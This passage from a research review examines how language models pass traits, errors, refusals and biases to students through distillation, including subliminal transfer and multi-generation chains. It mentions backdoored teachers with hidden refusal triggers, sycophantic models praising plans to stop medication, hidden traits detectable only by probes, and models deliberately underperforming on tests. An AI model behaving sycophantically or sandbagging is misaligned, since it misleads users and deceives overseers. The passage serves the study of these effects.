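Ordinary language seems to be less restricted. Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, started with an existing preference dataset, in which each prompt $p$ has a preferred answer $r^+$ and a rejected answer $r^-$. Their teacher wrote none of it. They gave the teacher a system prompt $s$, such as an instruction to reply in Spanish, and scored each pair by how much the prompt strengthened the teacher's preference for the better answer:

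$$\left[\log P(r^+\mid p,s) - \log P(r^-\mid p,s)\right] - \left[\log P(r^+\mid p) - \log P(r^-\mid p)\right]$$

A student trained on only the highest-scoring pairs, with no system prompt, replied in Spanish even though the data contained no Spanish. Students trained on other selections came to prefer a particular animal or took on the persona of an evil ruler. The effects also appeared in students from other model families.

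Their explanation treats each system prompt and each example as a vector, so that the log-probability of an answer is roughly the inner product of the two. Almost any example then has a slight positive or negative correlation with any trait. In 10,000 random examples, these correlations mostly cancel, leaving a total of about 100 times the typical correlation. If all the correlations are positive, the total is about 10,000 times the typical correlation. *Subliminal Effects in Your Data* (Syla and Li, 2026), a set of notes on a lecture by one of the researchers, adds the assumption that the vectors for the examples are roughly the same in all models, which lets the effect pass from one model to another.

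The failures with number lists suggest that this assumption is wrong for numbers. It is more plausible for ordinary sentences, which have meanings that all models learn. Blank's account also supports this, because a filter that removes only explicit mentions of a trait can leave fainter changes in meaning that any model could pick up. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites work by Draganov and colleagues in which a teacher's answers also passed traits to different models when the prompts covered a broad range of subjects. In some of these cases, the text may contain faint evidence of the trait rather than a signal with no meaning.

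This makes the use of models as judges and filters more important. If Zhipu used Claude's scores to select training data, as Anthropic says, the selection could have passed on some of Claude's preferences even if Claude wrote none of the text.

### What inspecting the data can rule out

Reading a dataset, or having a model read it, can't rule out that a student inherited something from its teacher. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to distinguish number lists generated by a teacher with a trait from control lists. Given one list of each kind, it would rank them correctly 53% of the time, barely better than chance.

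A whole dataset can still reveal a trait that is undetectable in a single list. If the 53% isn't a fluke, it corresponds to a difference of about a tenth of a standard deviation between the average scores of the two kinds of list. With 10,000 lists of each kind, that difference would be more than seven times the sampling error. Liu and colleagues also prove that the outputs a teacher produces under a trait prompt are, on average, more probable under that prompt than under neutral prompts. An investigator who has the teacher's base model and the training data could therefore test for a particular trait. Someone who has only the finished student can't run these tests, and the search is much harder for someone who doesn't know which trait to look for.

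Correctness checks remove the shared errors that the manuscript method relies on, but in the reasoning experiment a trait passed through such a check. Unusual preferences may therefore sometimes identify a teacher when errors no longer can, though this would still require a control with a different teacher.

How much of a trait passes through such data depends heavily on whether the teacher and student share starting weights. An investigator therefore needs to know which model each one's weights came from, even when trying to identify the source of the training data. In a restarted chain, every student starts from the same weights as its teacher did. This favours transfer at each step, but doesn't show whether a trait would last ten generations. The many open models built on Qwen could also pass traits to one another through data that looks harmless. Such transfer from Claude to Qwen should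 be much weaker, unless the training data is broad ordinary language, as it is in most distillation between companies.

Transfer could serve as a test of whether two models descend from the same weights. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o passed traits to each other through numbers, and Cloud and colleagues inferred that the two shared a checkpoint. Strong transfer between two models of unknown origin would likewise be good evidence of shared descent. A lack of transfer would be only weak evidence against it, because Ministral hardly passes traits even to a copy of itself.

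## How faithfully a student copies its teacher

Subliminal learning shows that a student can pick up a preference from data that seems unrelated to it. Fidelity is a separate matter. It is how closely the student copies its teacher's ordinary answers, both right and wrong, and any attempt to trace ancestry through shared errors depends on it. People easily confuse fidelity with accuracy because developers usually judge distillation by how well the student performs.

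### Measuring fidelity

A student can be as accurate as its teacher whether it copies the teacher perfectly or not at all. Suppose that each answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, and that they agree on a question when both are right or both are wrong. If they miss the same ten questions, they agree on all 100. If they miss none of the same questions, they agree on 80. If they share $x$ misses, they agree on $80+2x$. Two unrelated models whose mistakes fell at random would share about one miss, so they would agree on about 82.

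Top-answer agreement is the share of inputs for which both models rank the same answer first. It ignores how confident they are. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence compares all the probabilities that the teacher $T$ and student $S$ give to the possible answers $y$:

$$D(T\,\|\,S)=\sum_y p_T(y)\,\log\frac{p_T(y)}{p_S(y)}$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between teacher and student is zero only if every probability matches. If the teacher gives two answers probabilities of 60% and 40% and the student gives them 90% and 10%, the models agree on the top answer but the divergence is 0.31. Swapping the two models in the formula gives 0.23, so the order matters.

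The measure closest to the manuscript method is the share of the teacher's mistakes that the student repeats:

$$\frac{\text{questions where both give the same wrong answer}}{\text{questions the teacher gets wrong}}$$

The share of a teacher's mistakes that its student repeats needs a baseline, because unrelated models also fail on the same hard questions. *How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?* (2026) uses the same student trained without a teacher as the baseline for classifiers that sort jets, the sprays of particles produced in collisions. In all 30 teacher-student pairs, the distilled student repeated more of its teacher's mistakes than the baseline did. When two teachers disagreed about a jet that a classifier should reject, a student was more likely to accept it if its own teacher did. This second comparison is better evidence of copying because both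 students classify the same jet, so its difficulty can't explain the difference between them.

### Why capable students make poor copies

In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) studied fidelity separately from accuracy, which had been the focus of most distillation research. Their first teacher was a small network that classified handwritten digits. It had trained on only 200 images and was right about 85% of the time. When a student with the same architecture trained on enough images labelled with the teacher's probabilities, it agreed with the teacher on over 99% of new images, so it had copied most of the teacher's mistakes too.

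Larger networks copied much less faithfully. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, student and teacher agreed on fewer than 80% of new images even though they had the same architecture. The best method of varying the training images reached 86% agreement, with five networks acting together as the teacher. Students of a completely different teacher often agreed with this teacher almost as well, so much of the agreement did not come from copying.

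Lack of capacity can't be the main reason the student failed to match the teacher, since the two were the same size. In the tests with several networks as the teacher, doubling the student's depth added only two or three percentage points. The data was part of the problem, because the teacher's answers on a limited set of images don't determine its answers on other images. Adding training images helped the student match the teacher a little better on new images, but made the teacher harder to match on the training set.

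The more basic problem was optimisation. Ordinary training failed to find a faithful copy of the teacher, even though one was possible. In a smaller network, the student matched its teacher on only 79% of the images it was trained on after 300 passes through them, and on 83.3% after 5,000. Stanton and colleagues then started students from a blend of random weights and the teacher's final weights. When the teacher's weights made up a quarter or less of the blend, the trained students still matched the teacher poorly. At 37.5%, agreement rose to nearly 100%.

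Starting the student from the teacher's *initial* weights did not increase their agreement (77.1%, against 77.2% from random weights). Subliminal learning does depend on a shared starting point, perhaps because the teacher in most of those experiments moved only slightly from the shared weights, while Stanton's teachers trained all the way from random ones. Fine-tuned language models are more like the teachers in the subliminal learning experiments, so I expect higher fidelity between models that share a checkpoint.

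Poor copying can even help. Some of the CIFAR-100 students were more accurate than their teachers, which a perfect copy could never be. *Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification* (2026) analyses the gap between copying a flawed teacher and doing the task well. If $t_0$ is the true value, $t$ the teacher's output and $s$ the student's, the squared errors satisfy

$$E(t_0-s)^2 = E(t_0-t)^2 + E(t-s)^2 + 2E[(t_0-t)(t-s)]$$

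The student can beat the teacher only if the last term is negative enough, meaning that the student's departures from the teacher tend to go towards the truth. In language models, *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found only a weak correlation between a student's fidelity and its performance, so a good benchmark score is poor evidence that one model copied another.

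### Style, knowledge and reasoning

Early attempts to copy ChatGPT produced students that sounded like it but knew much less. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA models on ChatGPT answers that people had posted online. Crowdworkers rated about 70% of the best student's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. On Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, the same kind of training made the models worse:

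| Training data | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| No imitation data | 17 | 20 |
| Broad ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
| ChatGPT's answers to similar factual questions | 22 | 27 |

ChatGPT itself scored 31, so narrow imitation closed much of the gap.

The student copied ChatGPT's style almost completely. Where ChatGPT answered with a list, LLaMA did so 13% of the time before fine-tuning and 81% after. When ChatGPT answered the same prompts again, it used a list 83% of the time, which is about the highest score a copy could get. Gudibande and colleagues think fine-tuning mostly teaches a model how to present knowledge it gained in pre-training. Lists and a confident tone are too common among assistants to be good evidence that one model was trained on another's outputs, unlike rarer habits such as the syntactic traces of DeepSeek-R1.

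Students distilled from reasoning models have since been able to learn from the teacher's working as well as its answers, because the training text contains both. *NaturalThoughts* (2025) cites experiments in which as few as 1,000 good worked solutions greatly improved a student's mathematics. In *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026), removing the teacher's reasoning from the training data lowered a web-browsing student's success rate from 41.5% to 33.6%. Cutting each piece of reasoning short instead lowered it further, to between 26.8% and 31%, perhaps because the student learned to stop reasoning too early.

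But only some of the student's reasoning comes from its teacher. In *Where Did This Sentence Come From?*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025) had distilled models solve new maths and science problems, then compared the probabilities that the teacher, the original student and the distilled student gave each sentence. They attributed a sentence to the teacher if the teacher gave it a much higher probability than the original student did. They called it "boosted" if those two models gave it about the same probability but distillation had changed its probability, usually upwards. Together these two kinds made up over 70% of sentences. Sentences attributed to the teacher were most common near the start, where the model plans its approach, and were more common in correct answers than in wrong ones.

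Boosted sentences, by contrast, were more common in the wrong answers of two of the three models, so distillation also strengthened some of the original student's unhelpful habits. The study covers models of up to 8 billion parameters. Its labels are weaker evidence of descent than their names suggest, because another strong reasoning model might have found the same sentences probable.

### Copying a way of working

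*Agent trajectories as programs* (Oderinwale, 2026) compared the actions of Claude 3.7 Sonnet with those of SWE-agent-LM-32B, a Qwen model fine-tuned on records of Claude fixing software. The Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how far two distributions lie from their average and runs from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap), was 0.25 between teacher and student. It averaged 0.52 between models from different generations of one family, and was 0.53 between runs of the same model in two different scaffolds (the software that lets a model use tools).

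The teacher and student also shared their most distinctive habit, creating a file and immediately running a test. The teacher did this 9.7 times as often as the baseline, and the student 6.0 times as often. Their shared scaffold probably doesn't explain the whole resemblance, because most of the Claude and GPT models in the comparison also ran in it. The comparison lacks a control, however, because it doesn't include the Qwen model before it trained on Claude's records.

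Oderinwale suggests that copying the teacher's procedure may help the student succeed, but the evidence is very weak. The student's successful runs shared 20.4% of the teacher's patterns of tool use, and its failed runs shared 19.3%. Such a small difference in a single pair of models could easily arise if the successful runs were on easier tasks.

### On-policy distillation

In on-policy distillation, the student writes its own answers and the teacher supplies probabilities for each token, so the student gets corrections in situations it reaches itself. Armandpour, Ilhan and colleagues (2026), in *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation*, report that the developers of Qwen3, MiMo and GLM-5 all use it. Without training any student, they measured whether the teacher's corrections pointed towards tokens that led to right answers. The corrections were more useful on failing attempts than on successful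 ones, but barely useful on average. For the smallest student on a reading test, the mean cosine similarity between the teacher's correction and the ideal one was 0.044 on failing attempts and 0.011 on successful ones. Some disagreements between teacher and student were only about style, such as whether to write "four" or "4". A student may therefore pick up much of its teacher's style along with any improvement in reasoning.

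Whether a student also absorbs its teacher's errors depends on the direction of the KL divergence it is trained to minimise. In *ErrOPD*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained teachers to end a list one item early in about 20% of their answers, a mistake the students almost never made. Minimising forward KL, $D(T\,\|\,S)$, raised the students' error rate by 13 to 23 percentage points within 42 training steps, while minimising reverse KL, $D(S\,\|\,T)$, raised it by less than 0.05 points. Students given ordinary fine-tuning on the teacher's text made the error about as often as the teacher did.

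The reason is that a reverse-KL update to a token is proportional to the probability the student already gives it. Let $q$ be the teacher's probability of making the error and $p$ the student's, and write $\text{logit}(u)=\ln\frac{u}{1-u}$. With learning rate $\eta$, the student's log-odds of making the error rise at roughly these rates:

$$\text{forward: } 2\eta(q-p) \qquad\qquad \text{reverse: } 2\eta\,p(1-p)\left[\text{logit}(q)-\text{logit}(p)\right]$$

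For $q=0.2$ and $p=0.0007$, the forward rate starts almost 50 times higher than the reverse rate. To test this explanation, Li and colleagues scaled up the reverse-KL update to match the size of the forward-KL update at the point where the list could end, and the error then passed to the student. They caution that the formula doesn't predict the speed of transfer well.

Reverse KL delays the transfer of a teacher's errors to its student more than it prevents it. When training lasted five times the original 42 steps, three of eight Qwen3 students adopted the teacher's mistake. Qwen3 students that already made the mistake in 0.11% of answers before training came to make it at least half as often as the teacher within the original 42 steps.

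Reverse KL makes tracing harder because it is slowest to pass on rare errors, which are the best evidence of descent. When Qwen3 students always chose the most probable token, their lists looked nearly perfect, but when they sampled their answers, the error appeared at the teacher's rate. An investigator should therefore sample many answers to each probe.

A student's errors can also affect its teacher's guidance. In *Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026), teachers continued students' failed attempts. As the part written by the student grew longer, the share of correct continuations fell from 82% to 29%, and the share that ended in the student's wrong answer rose from 1% to 35%. The teacher may then reinforce mistakes that it wouldn't have made by itself.

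### Refusals and calibration

Gudibande's student models became less toxic as they trained on more ChatGPT conversations, because they learned to decline requests as ChatGPT did. But Anthropic says that Claude's safeguards do not transfer to models distilled from it. Both can be true if the training data differ, since ordinary conversations include refusals, while a collection of coding or maths answers may contain almost none. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) found that distillation on harmless tasks can even weaken refusals the student had already learned.

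A rare kind of refusal is harder to copy from text. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) used teachers with a backdoor, a hidden trigger that made them refuse almost every time it appeared. Students trained on the teachers' text inherited little of this behaviour, while students trained on their probabilities could inherit much more. In *SafeSteer* (2026), the teacher refused nearly all harmless requests, but students gained safety features from it without becoming overcautious. *ThinkSafe* (2026) found that training on answers from a different model family sometimes made a student safer but consistently weakened its reasoning.

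A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Stanton and colleagues found that among students trained to copy an ensemble of networks, the most faithful student was always the best calibrated, even when it wasn't the most accurate. That result comes mainly from image classifiers and may not hold for language models trained only on sampled text, which contains less information about the teacher's uncertainty.

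### Theories of reliability and safety over repeated distillation

Two theoretical papers from 2026 ask what happens to refusals over many generations. Du, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Safety Trade-off in AI Distillation*, define reliability $R$ as the probability that a model answers an ordinary request, and safety $S$ as the probability that it refuses a hazardous one. They relate the two by

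$$\text{logit}(R)+\text{logit}(S)=K$$

where $K$ measures how well the model tells the two kinds of request apart. By itself, the equation only defines $K$, since any $R$ and $S$ give some value. The testable claim is that $K$ stays fixed when a developer makes the same model more or less willing to refuse. Data from one such model fit this well, with $K$ near 3.47. That value allows 85% for both $R$ and $S$, but raising $R$ to 95% lowers $S$ to about 63%.

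In their model of a chain, each new student loses a fraction $a$ of its teacher's $K$ because it is smaller, and recovers some by imitating the teacher with strength $\gamma$. The change per generation is approximately

$$\Delta K \approx -aK + 4\gamma(R+S-1)$$

If the models have no overall lean towards answering or refusing, $K$ survives only when $\gamma$ exceeds $a$. Both $R$ and $S$ settle near 98% when $a$ is half of $\gamma$, near 76% when it is nine-tenths of $\gamma$, and at 50%, or chance, once it reaches $\gamma$. If new students lean strongly towards answering or refusing, the first teacher's $K$ may also need to be above a threshold to be passed on.

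This version assumes weak imitation. Yi, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Reliability-Safety Bounds and Finite-Alignment Dynamics in AI Knowledge Distillation*, drop that assumption. For a restarted chain, their model comes down to simple arithmetic. Let $c$ be the chance that a student refuses a hazardous request when its teacher refuses, and $b$ the chance when its teacher answers. Then

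$$S_{n+1}=b+(c-b)S_n$$

In one example, $c$ is about 0.97 and $b$ about 0.60. Even if the first teacher never refuses hazardous requests, the models after it refuse 60%, 82% and 91% of them, and the rate eventually reaches 96%. A first teacher that always refuses leads to the same 96%. As in iterated learning with a shared prior, the model each student starts from determines the outcome, and the first teacher's influence disappears.

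The result is different if each student inherits its starting tendencies from its teacher but loses a fraction of them. The tendencies persist only if that fraction is below $\tanh\gamma/(1+\tanh\gamma)$, or about 42% when $\gamma=0.9$. With no loss, the chain goes to an extreme that depends on the first model, such as perfect discrimination or answering everything.

The second paper also proves an upper limit on $K$ for any model whose response depends on the request only through the model's internal state. The limit depends on how much more likely an internal state can be under one kind of request than under the other. If some state occurs only with hazardous requests, as may well happen in large networks, the limit is infinite and excludes no value of $K$.

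Both theories treat all hazardous requests alike and allow only two responses. More seriously, they assume that a student imitates its teacher as strongly on hazardous requests as on ordinary ones. But distillation data often contain few hazardous requests, and neither theory accounts for how training on harmless tasks affects a student's existing refusals. The experimental checks in both papers vary a model's willingness to refuse, but neither paper tests its predictions on an actual chain of models.

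## Whether a bias or value grows, holds or fades over generations

Several teams have built real chains of models and measured a trait at every generation. Their results seem to conflict. A political bias in GPT-2 grew, and the gap between a model's accuracy in judging men and in judging women mostly widened. A preference for owls faded slowly, and seven other traits usually held steady or faded. Much of the conflict comes from how the researchers built their chains.

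### Political bias in GPT-2

The earliest of these experiments, Wang's, was first posted in October 2024. The team fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model, on 1,518 American news articles, a third each from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. Each later generation was trained on its predecessor's continuations of the articles, as in Shumailov's experiment. A classifier then labelled the political leaning of each generated article.

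GPT-2 had a bias before any of this training. The classifier labelled 46.8% of its articles right-leaning, 47.9% centrist and about 5% left-leaning. Fine-tuning on the balanced human articles raised the right-leaning share to 53.7%, when it should have lowered it towards a third. The share reached 67.6% in the sixth generation of training on generated text and then levelled off. In one article about Donald Trump's immigration policy, the first model dropped the original's criticism of him, and by the fourth generation the text was almost entirely about his personal qualities.

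The writing also became repetitive and incoherent, while perplexity fell, because repetitive text is easy to predict.

In the first version of the paper, keeping 10% of the real articles in every round, or accumulating all the earlier data, controlled both the bias and the loss of quality. But in the published version, from December 2025, Wang's team concludes that the bias can keep growing even when collapse is under control. The team had already warned that real data might not help if it was itself biased.

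To show that bias can grow without sampling error, the team also simulated a chain of curves, each fitted to 100,000 numbers drawn from the one before. When they gave more weight to numbers that were more likely under the previous curve, the chain moved towards its original bias and became narrower. Without the weights, it stayed where it was. If the weight is the previous curve's density $p$, each round produces a curve proportional to $p^2$. This makes likely numbers even more likely, so any bias would grow. The simulation can't show whether fine-tuning a language model works in a similar way.

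### Seven traits under imitation

In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) tested whether such growth is typical. (An operation is idempotent if repeating it changes nothing.) The seven traits they tested were mystical bliss, harmful advice, hopelessness, a superstitious belief in luck, sycophancy, pessimism about the chipmaker Nvidia's shares, and contempt for people. They used restarted chains. They fine-tuned a seed model on a few examples of one trait, then trained a fresh copy of the initial model on the seed model's answers to everyday requests for advice. Each later model was another fresh copy, trained on the previous model's answers.

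GPT-4o-mini scored each model's answers to 12 questions on a scale from 1 to 100. The researchers counted a trait as growing if any model from the fourth generation onwards scored at least 15 points above the seed model. Because a single high score was enough, noise probably raised the count more than it lowered it.

Traits mostly held when there was plenty of data. Bliss stayed roughly level when each generation trained on 250 or 1,000 answers, and it lasted at least 20 generations when there were enough seed examples. Results were erratic with little data. Belief in luck grew when the seed model had 24 examples and each later generation had 30 or 40 answers. With 26 seed examples, the belief fell almost to zero by the sixth generation.

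To imitate training on web text, the team also had models write and learn from free-standing documents instead of answers. They ran 270 of these chains across three traits and four models, and the trait grew in only 12. In the largest model, Qwen3-32B, the bliss and misalignment traits grew when each generation had 30 documents, but held or faded when it had 50.

Chance probably explains some of this sensitivity to dataset size. If half of a model's answers show a trait, the share in a sample of 30 will typically be off by about nine percentage points, compared with less than two in a sample of 1,000. The next generation learns from the sample, errors included, so a trait can become more or less common by chance when datasets are small.

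But chance can't explain all of the growth. When the researchers reran the chains in which a trait had grown, using the same seed models but new random numbers, the trait grew again in 43 of 170 runs. Hopelessness was the trait in 36 of those 43, so it seems to have been especially likely to grow from some of its seed models.

When they retrained the seed model as well, the trait grew in only one of 170 runs. That result makes growth look more fragile than it is, because the team had deliberately chosen numbers of seed examples close to the minimum that would instil a trait. For hopelessness, increasing the number from 14 to 16 took the seed model from barely showing the trait to showing it often. Many of the retrained seed models therefore never acquired the trait, so their chains had nothing to amplify.

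When a trait grew over generations, it usually ruined the models' writing. One chain that became more superstitious eventually produced little except lucky emojis, and models that expressed hopelessness repeated apologies. Sycophancy was a worrying exception, because sycophantic models remained superficially fluent while praising users for plans such as stopping their medication.

### Preference optimisation and continued weights

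Roe's team found reliable growth in only one kind of chain. In that chain, they trained each model by preference optimisation, taking the chosen answer in each pair from the previous generation and the rejected one from the initial model. This setup represents a company that keeps updating a model for users who always prefer its newest version.

When each generation continued training from the previous one's weights, bliss and belief in luck grew strongly, contempt for people grew moderately, and misalignment barely grew. The models' writing mostly stayed coherent, although sentences became much shorter. The first models in these chains scored about the same as the initial model, so growth could begin from a difference too small for the judge to detect.

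When each generation started again from the initial model, traits mostly didn't grow. They grew only with both a constant learning rate and a large dataset, and even then the score stopped rising after the second generation.

A simplified calculation explains why the starting weights matter so much. Let $x_n$ be how much more strongly generation $n$ shows a trait than the initial model does. Suppose that one round of preference training adds $s$ times the difference between the chosen and rejected answers. Then

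$$\text{continued: } x_n = (1+s)\,x_{n-1} \qquad\qquad \text{restarted: } x_n = s\,x_{n-1}$$

The trait grows in a continued chain whenever $s$ is positive, but in a restarted chain only when $s$ is greater than 1. With $s=0.3$, five generations multiply the trait by 3.7 in the continued chain and reduce it to about a quarter of 1% of its starting size in the restarted one. This agrees with the experiments, where the trait grew in continued chains under a wide range of settings but grew only slightly in restarted chains under aggressive settings.

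Continuing the weights isn't enough without the preference for newer answers. The team also let Qwen3-4B train repeatedly on its own documents without ever restarting it, and no trait clearly grew. A model that learns from a fair sample of its own text already fits that text as well as it can. If $p_\theta(y)$ is the probability it gives to a text $y$, the average update from its own samples is

$$\sum_y p_\theta(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y) = \nabla_\theta \sum_y p_\theta(y) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

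Only sampling noise changes such a model. Hopelessness was again an exception. It sometimes grew in continued chains that learned from chat answers, about as often as it did in restarted ones.

Roe and colleagues recommend that developers limit the number of successive rounds of preference training. They warn particularly about sycophancy, because users may consistently reward agreement. A model that deliberately underperforms on ability tests could also become more inclined to do so if its training rewards caution. This advice goes beyond the experiments, which used small datasets and a simulated public whose preference for the trait never weakened.

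### An owl preference over ten generations

In Roe's chains, the training text openly displayed the trait. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a trait could also last when the text showed no sign of it, by extending the number-list experiment on subliminal learning from one step to ten.

The experiment began with three copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, fine-tuned on short answers that named the owl. Each of these teachers then continued 30,000 lists of numbers, and a filter kept only the replies made of digits and punctuation. A fresh copy of the original model trained on the remaining replies and wrote the next set of lists. Only the three teachers saw the word "owl" in training.

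The researchers asked each model 20 questions about animals, three times each, and counted the answers that mentioned owls. The original model mentioned owls in none of its 300 answers, while the teachers mentioned them in every answer. Across the three chains, the rate fell to 55.6% in the first generation and 21.1% (38 of 180 answers) in the tenth.

More than half of the total loss came in the first step, the only one in which the training data changed from owl text to numbers. Over the next nine steps, the rate fell by an average of about 10% of its value per step, and the decline slowed towards the end.

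#### What the probe measures

The team also looked inside the models with an activation probe. (Elsewhere in this account a probe is a question, but this one is a measurement of a model's internal state.) Let $h(M,q)$ be the list of numbers that represents model $M$'s state at one layer when it has read question $q$ and is about to answer. For each teacher $T_r$, the team averaged its difference from the base model $B$ over a separate set of 20 questions:

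$$d_r = \operatorname{mean}_q\left[h(T_r,q)-h(B,q)\right]$$

To score the models in one chain, they added the differences for the *other two* teachers and scaled the sum to length 1. Call this direction $v_r$. A model's score is how far it has moved from the base along that direction:

$$\pi_r(M,q) = v_r\cdot\left[h(M,q)-h(B,q)\right]$$

For example, suppose the direction is $(0.6, 0.8)$. A teacher that has moved by $(6, 8)$ scores 10, and a student that has moved by $(5, 5)$ scores 7, so the student keeps 0.7 of the teacher's value. The direction is built without the chain's own teacher, so a high score can't simply reflect that teacher's quirks.

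In the tenth generation, the models kept about 0.58 of their teachers' values at two of the three layers the team tracked, and 0.47 at the third. They had therefore kept much more of the change internally than their answers suggested.

#### A trait that doesn't show

The models had trained with Qwen's default system prompt. When the researchers removed it, none of the tenth generation's 180 answers mentioned owls, but the probe still gave a positive score on every question. With a prompt that told the models they were ChatGPT, three of 180 answers mentioned owls. The teachers still mentioned owls in 75% to 87% of answers without the default prompt, so the word count could still detect the bias in them.

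A positive score could have come from something other than owls, since the students also scored positively on a decoy direction that the team built from two sets of questions about dolphins. Two control chains scored essentially zero on the main probe, which helps to rule this out for that probe. One chain began with an ordinary model, and in the other almost none of the teacher's output passed the filter.

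The steering test provides stronger evidence. The researchers used the average difference between a tenth-generation student and the base model as a steering vector for the base model. With no system prompt, the steered model mentioned owls in 18.9% of its answers, although those students never mentioned owls without one. Vectors from the control chains never made the base model mention owls.

This shows that the students' internal change includes something that can make a model mention owls. It doesn't show how close the students were to mentioning owls without the prompt, because at the strength that gave 18.9%, the added vector was almost as large as the model's state.

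The probe's score also fell to between 0.26 and 0.29 of the teachers' values when the researchers removed the prompt. The preference may show only when the internal shift exceeds some threshold. Liu and colleagues propose something similar for a single step of subliminal learning.

The probe can reveal an inherited trait that doesn't show up in the model's answers to questions, but it requires access to the teacher models, which someone tracing an unknown model won't usually have. Measuring how the student differs from its base model requires only the base model for comparison, although an investigator would still have to know which trait to look for.

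#### Selected chains

The three chains aren't a representative sample of owl teachers. The team trained eight teachers that differed only in their random seeds, and all eight always mentioned owls. But the share of their output that passed the filter ranged from 1.5% to 96.5%, which would leave a first student with between about 450 and 29,000 number lists. The researchers chose one of the three seeds in advance and the other two because a lot of their output passed. The figures therefore describe how a trait decays once it gets through the first step, but provide little evidence of how often it gets through.

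Larger adapters didn't help the trait pass to students. Teachers that had them wrote about owls in 72% to 83% of their number lists, so the filter removed most of the data, and their first students almost never mentioned owls. A filter that checks only format can stop a trait if it appears too openly in the teacher's output.

#### Slow decay or a floor

Vo and colleagues fitted a curve to the probe's scores from the first seven generations, with the score in generation $k$ proportional to $k^{-0.11}$. The curve predicted the scores for the next three generations almost exactly. On this curve, doubling the length of the chain lowers the score by only about 7%. The score would still be 0.51 of the teacher's value at generation 30 and 0.45 at generation 100, but would eventually approach zero.

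A curve that never reaches zero fits those three generations about as well. One example is

$$0.55 + 0.19\times 0.8^{\,k-1}$$

| | Gen. 8 | Gen. 9 | Gen. 10 | Gen. 30 | Gen. 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed | 0.587 | 0.583 | 0.575 | | |
| Slow decay to zero | 0.589 | 0.582 | 0.575 | 0.51 | 0.45 |
| Decay to a floor of 0.55 | 0.590 | 0.582 | 0.576 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

The first curve has somewhat stronger support because it predicted data that the researchers hadn't used to fit it, whereas anyone can choose a floor after seeing the data. Still, the curves differ by only 0.04 even at generation 30. The owl answers are less useful because each chain's rate in the tenth generation comes from only 60 answers to 20 questions.

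The loss per step fell from 4.5% in the early generations to 1.5% in the later ones. If a restarted chain drifted back to the base model at a constant rate, it would lose the same fraction at every step. The loss may have slowed because the trait consists of several internal changes, and those that are hardest for students to copy disappear first.

Nobody has yet tested whether a model that never mentions owls can still pass a preference for owls to the next model. If it can, a chain could include generations that show no sign of the trait but still pass it on.

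### Gender bias in generated biographies

Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin studied a bias that the base model already had. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* reports chains built from Qwen2.5-0.5B and biographies of people in 28 professions. The model reads a biography and chooses between two professions, such as nurse and physician. For each profession $c$, the researchers compared how often the model recognised men and women who worked in it:

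$$g_c = \text{accuracy for men} - \text{accuracy for women}$$

They squared these differences, averaged them over the professions and took the square root, so larger gaps count more and their direction doesn't matter. The original model scored 10.32 percentage points. After training on real biographies, it scored 13.18, and the chains started from this trained model.

The model then wrote new biographies in one of two ways. In seeded generation, it completed real biographies from their first 30 tokens, so roughly half of the training text was still written by humans. In few-shot generation, it was given three real biographies as examples and wrote a new one. The researchers tried both methods in continued and restarted chains, and also trained a control model repeatedly on the real biographies.

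| Chain | Start | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continued, seeded | 13.18 | 15.84 | 15.37 | 15.90 | 20.37 | 19.38 |
| Continued, few-shot | 13.18 | 16.36 | 18.82 | 15.64 | 13.93 | 13.45 |
| Restarted, seeded | 13.18 | 17.51 | 17.40 | 14.15 | 18.34 | 17.92 |
| Restarted, few-shot | 13.18 | 16.39 | 16.44 | 18.15 | 19.66 | 18.90 |
| Human text only | 13.18 | 12.57 | 11.31 | 12.44 | 12.57 | |

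The control is the most convincing part. Its gap stayed close to where it began, so repeated training alone didn't cause the increases, and generated text very probably did.

In the continued few-shot chain, the gap rose to 18.82 and then fell almost back to where it started, which doesn't fit the paper's claim that bias consistently grows. But by the end the model scored 24.63% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test with four options per question, which is about what guessing would score. Its accuracy on professions had also fallen, from 80% to 72%. A model that can no longer tell the professions apart will treat men and women more equally because it does badly on both, so the fall in the gap is poor evidence that the bias went away.

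The paper also says that bias grew before the model visibly deteriorated, and cites falling perplexity as evidence that the model still looked healthy. In the continued seeded chain, perplexity fell from 16.07 to 10.55. But the researchers measured it on the text each model had just trained on, which came increasingly from the model itself. The drop shows that this text became easier for the model to predict but, as with GPT-2, doesn't show that the model was healthy.

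MMLU is a better test of the claim. By the fourth generation of the continued seeded chain, the score had fallen from 42.14% to 33.82%, so the largest gap appeared in a model that was already much weaker. But the control fell nearly as far, to 34.57%, after the same number of rounds, so most of the damage came from repeated training on a small, narrow set of biographies rather than from generated text. The first restarted seeded generation supports the paper's claim better, because its gap rose by more than four points while its MMLU score didn't change.

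The gap is a noisy measure. At the seeded chain's peak, three professions (attorney, interior designer and physician) accounted for more than half of the sum of squares. The gap for physicians rose from 5 points to 44 and then fell to 12 in consecutive generations. Other changes were steadier. By the fifth generation, the model recognised female nurses 43 points more often than male nurses, up from 9 points at the start.

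### Why the results differ

The experiments differ in several ways at once, so comparisons within a study are more reliable than comparisons between them.

| Chain | Each generation starts from | Trait in the base model | Result |
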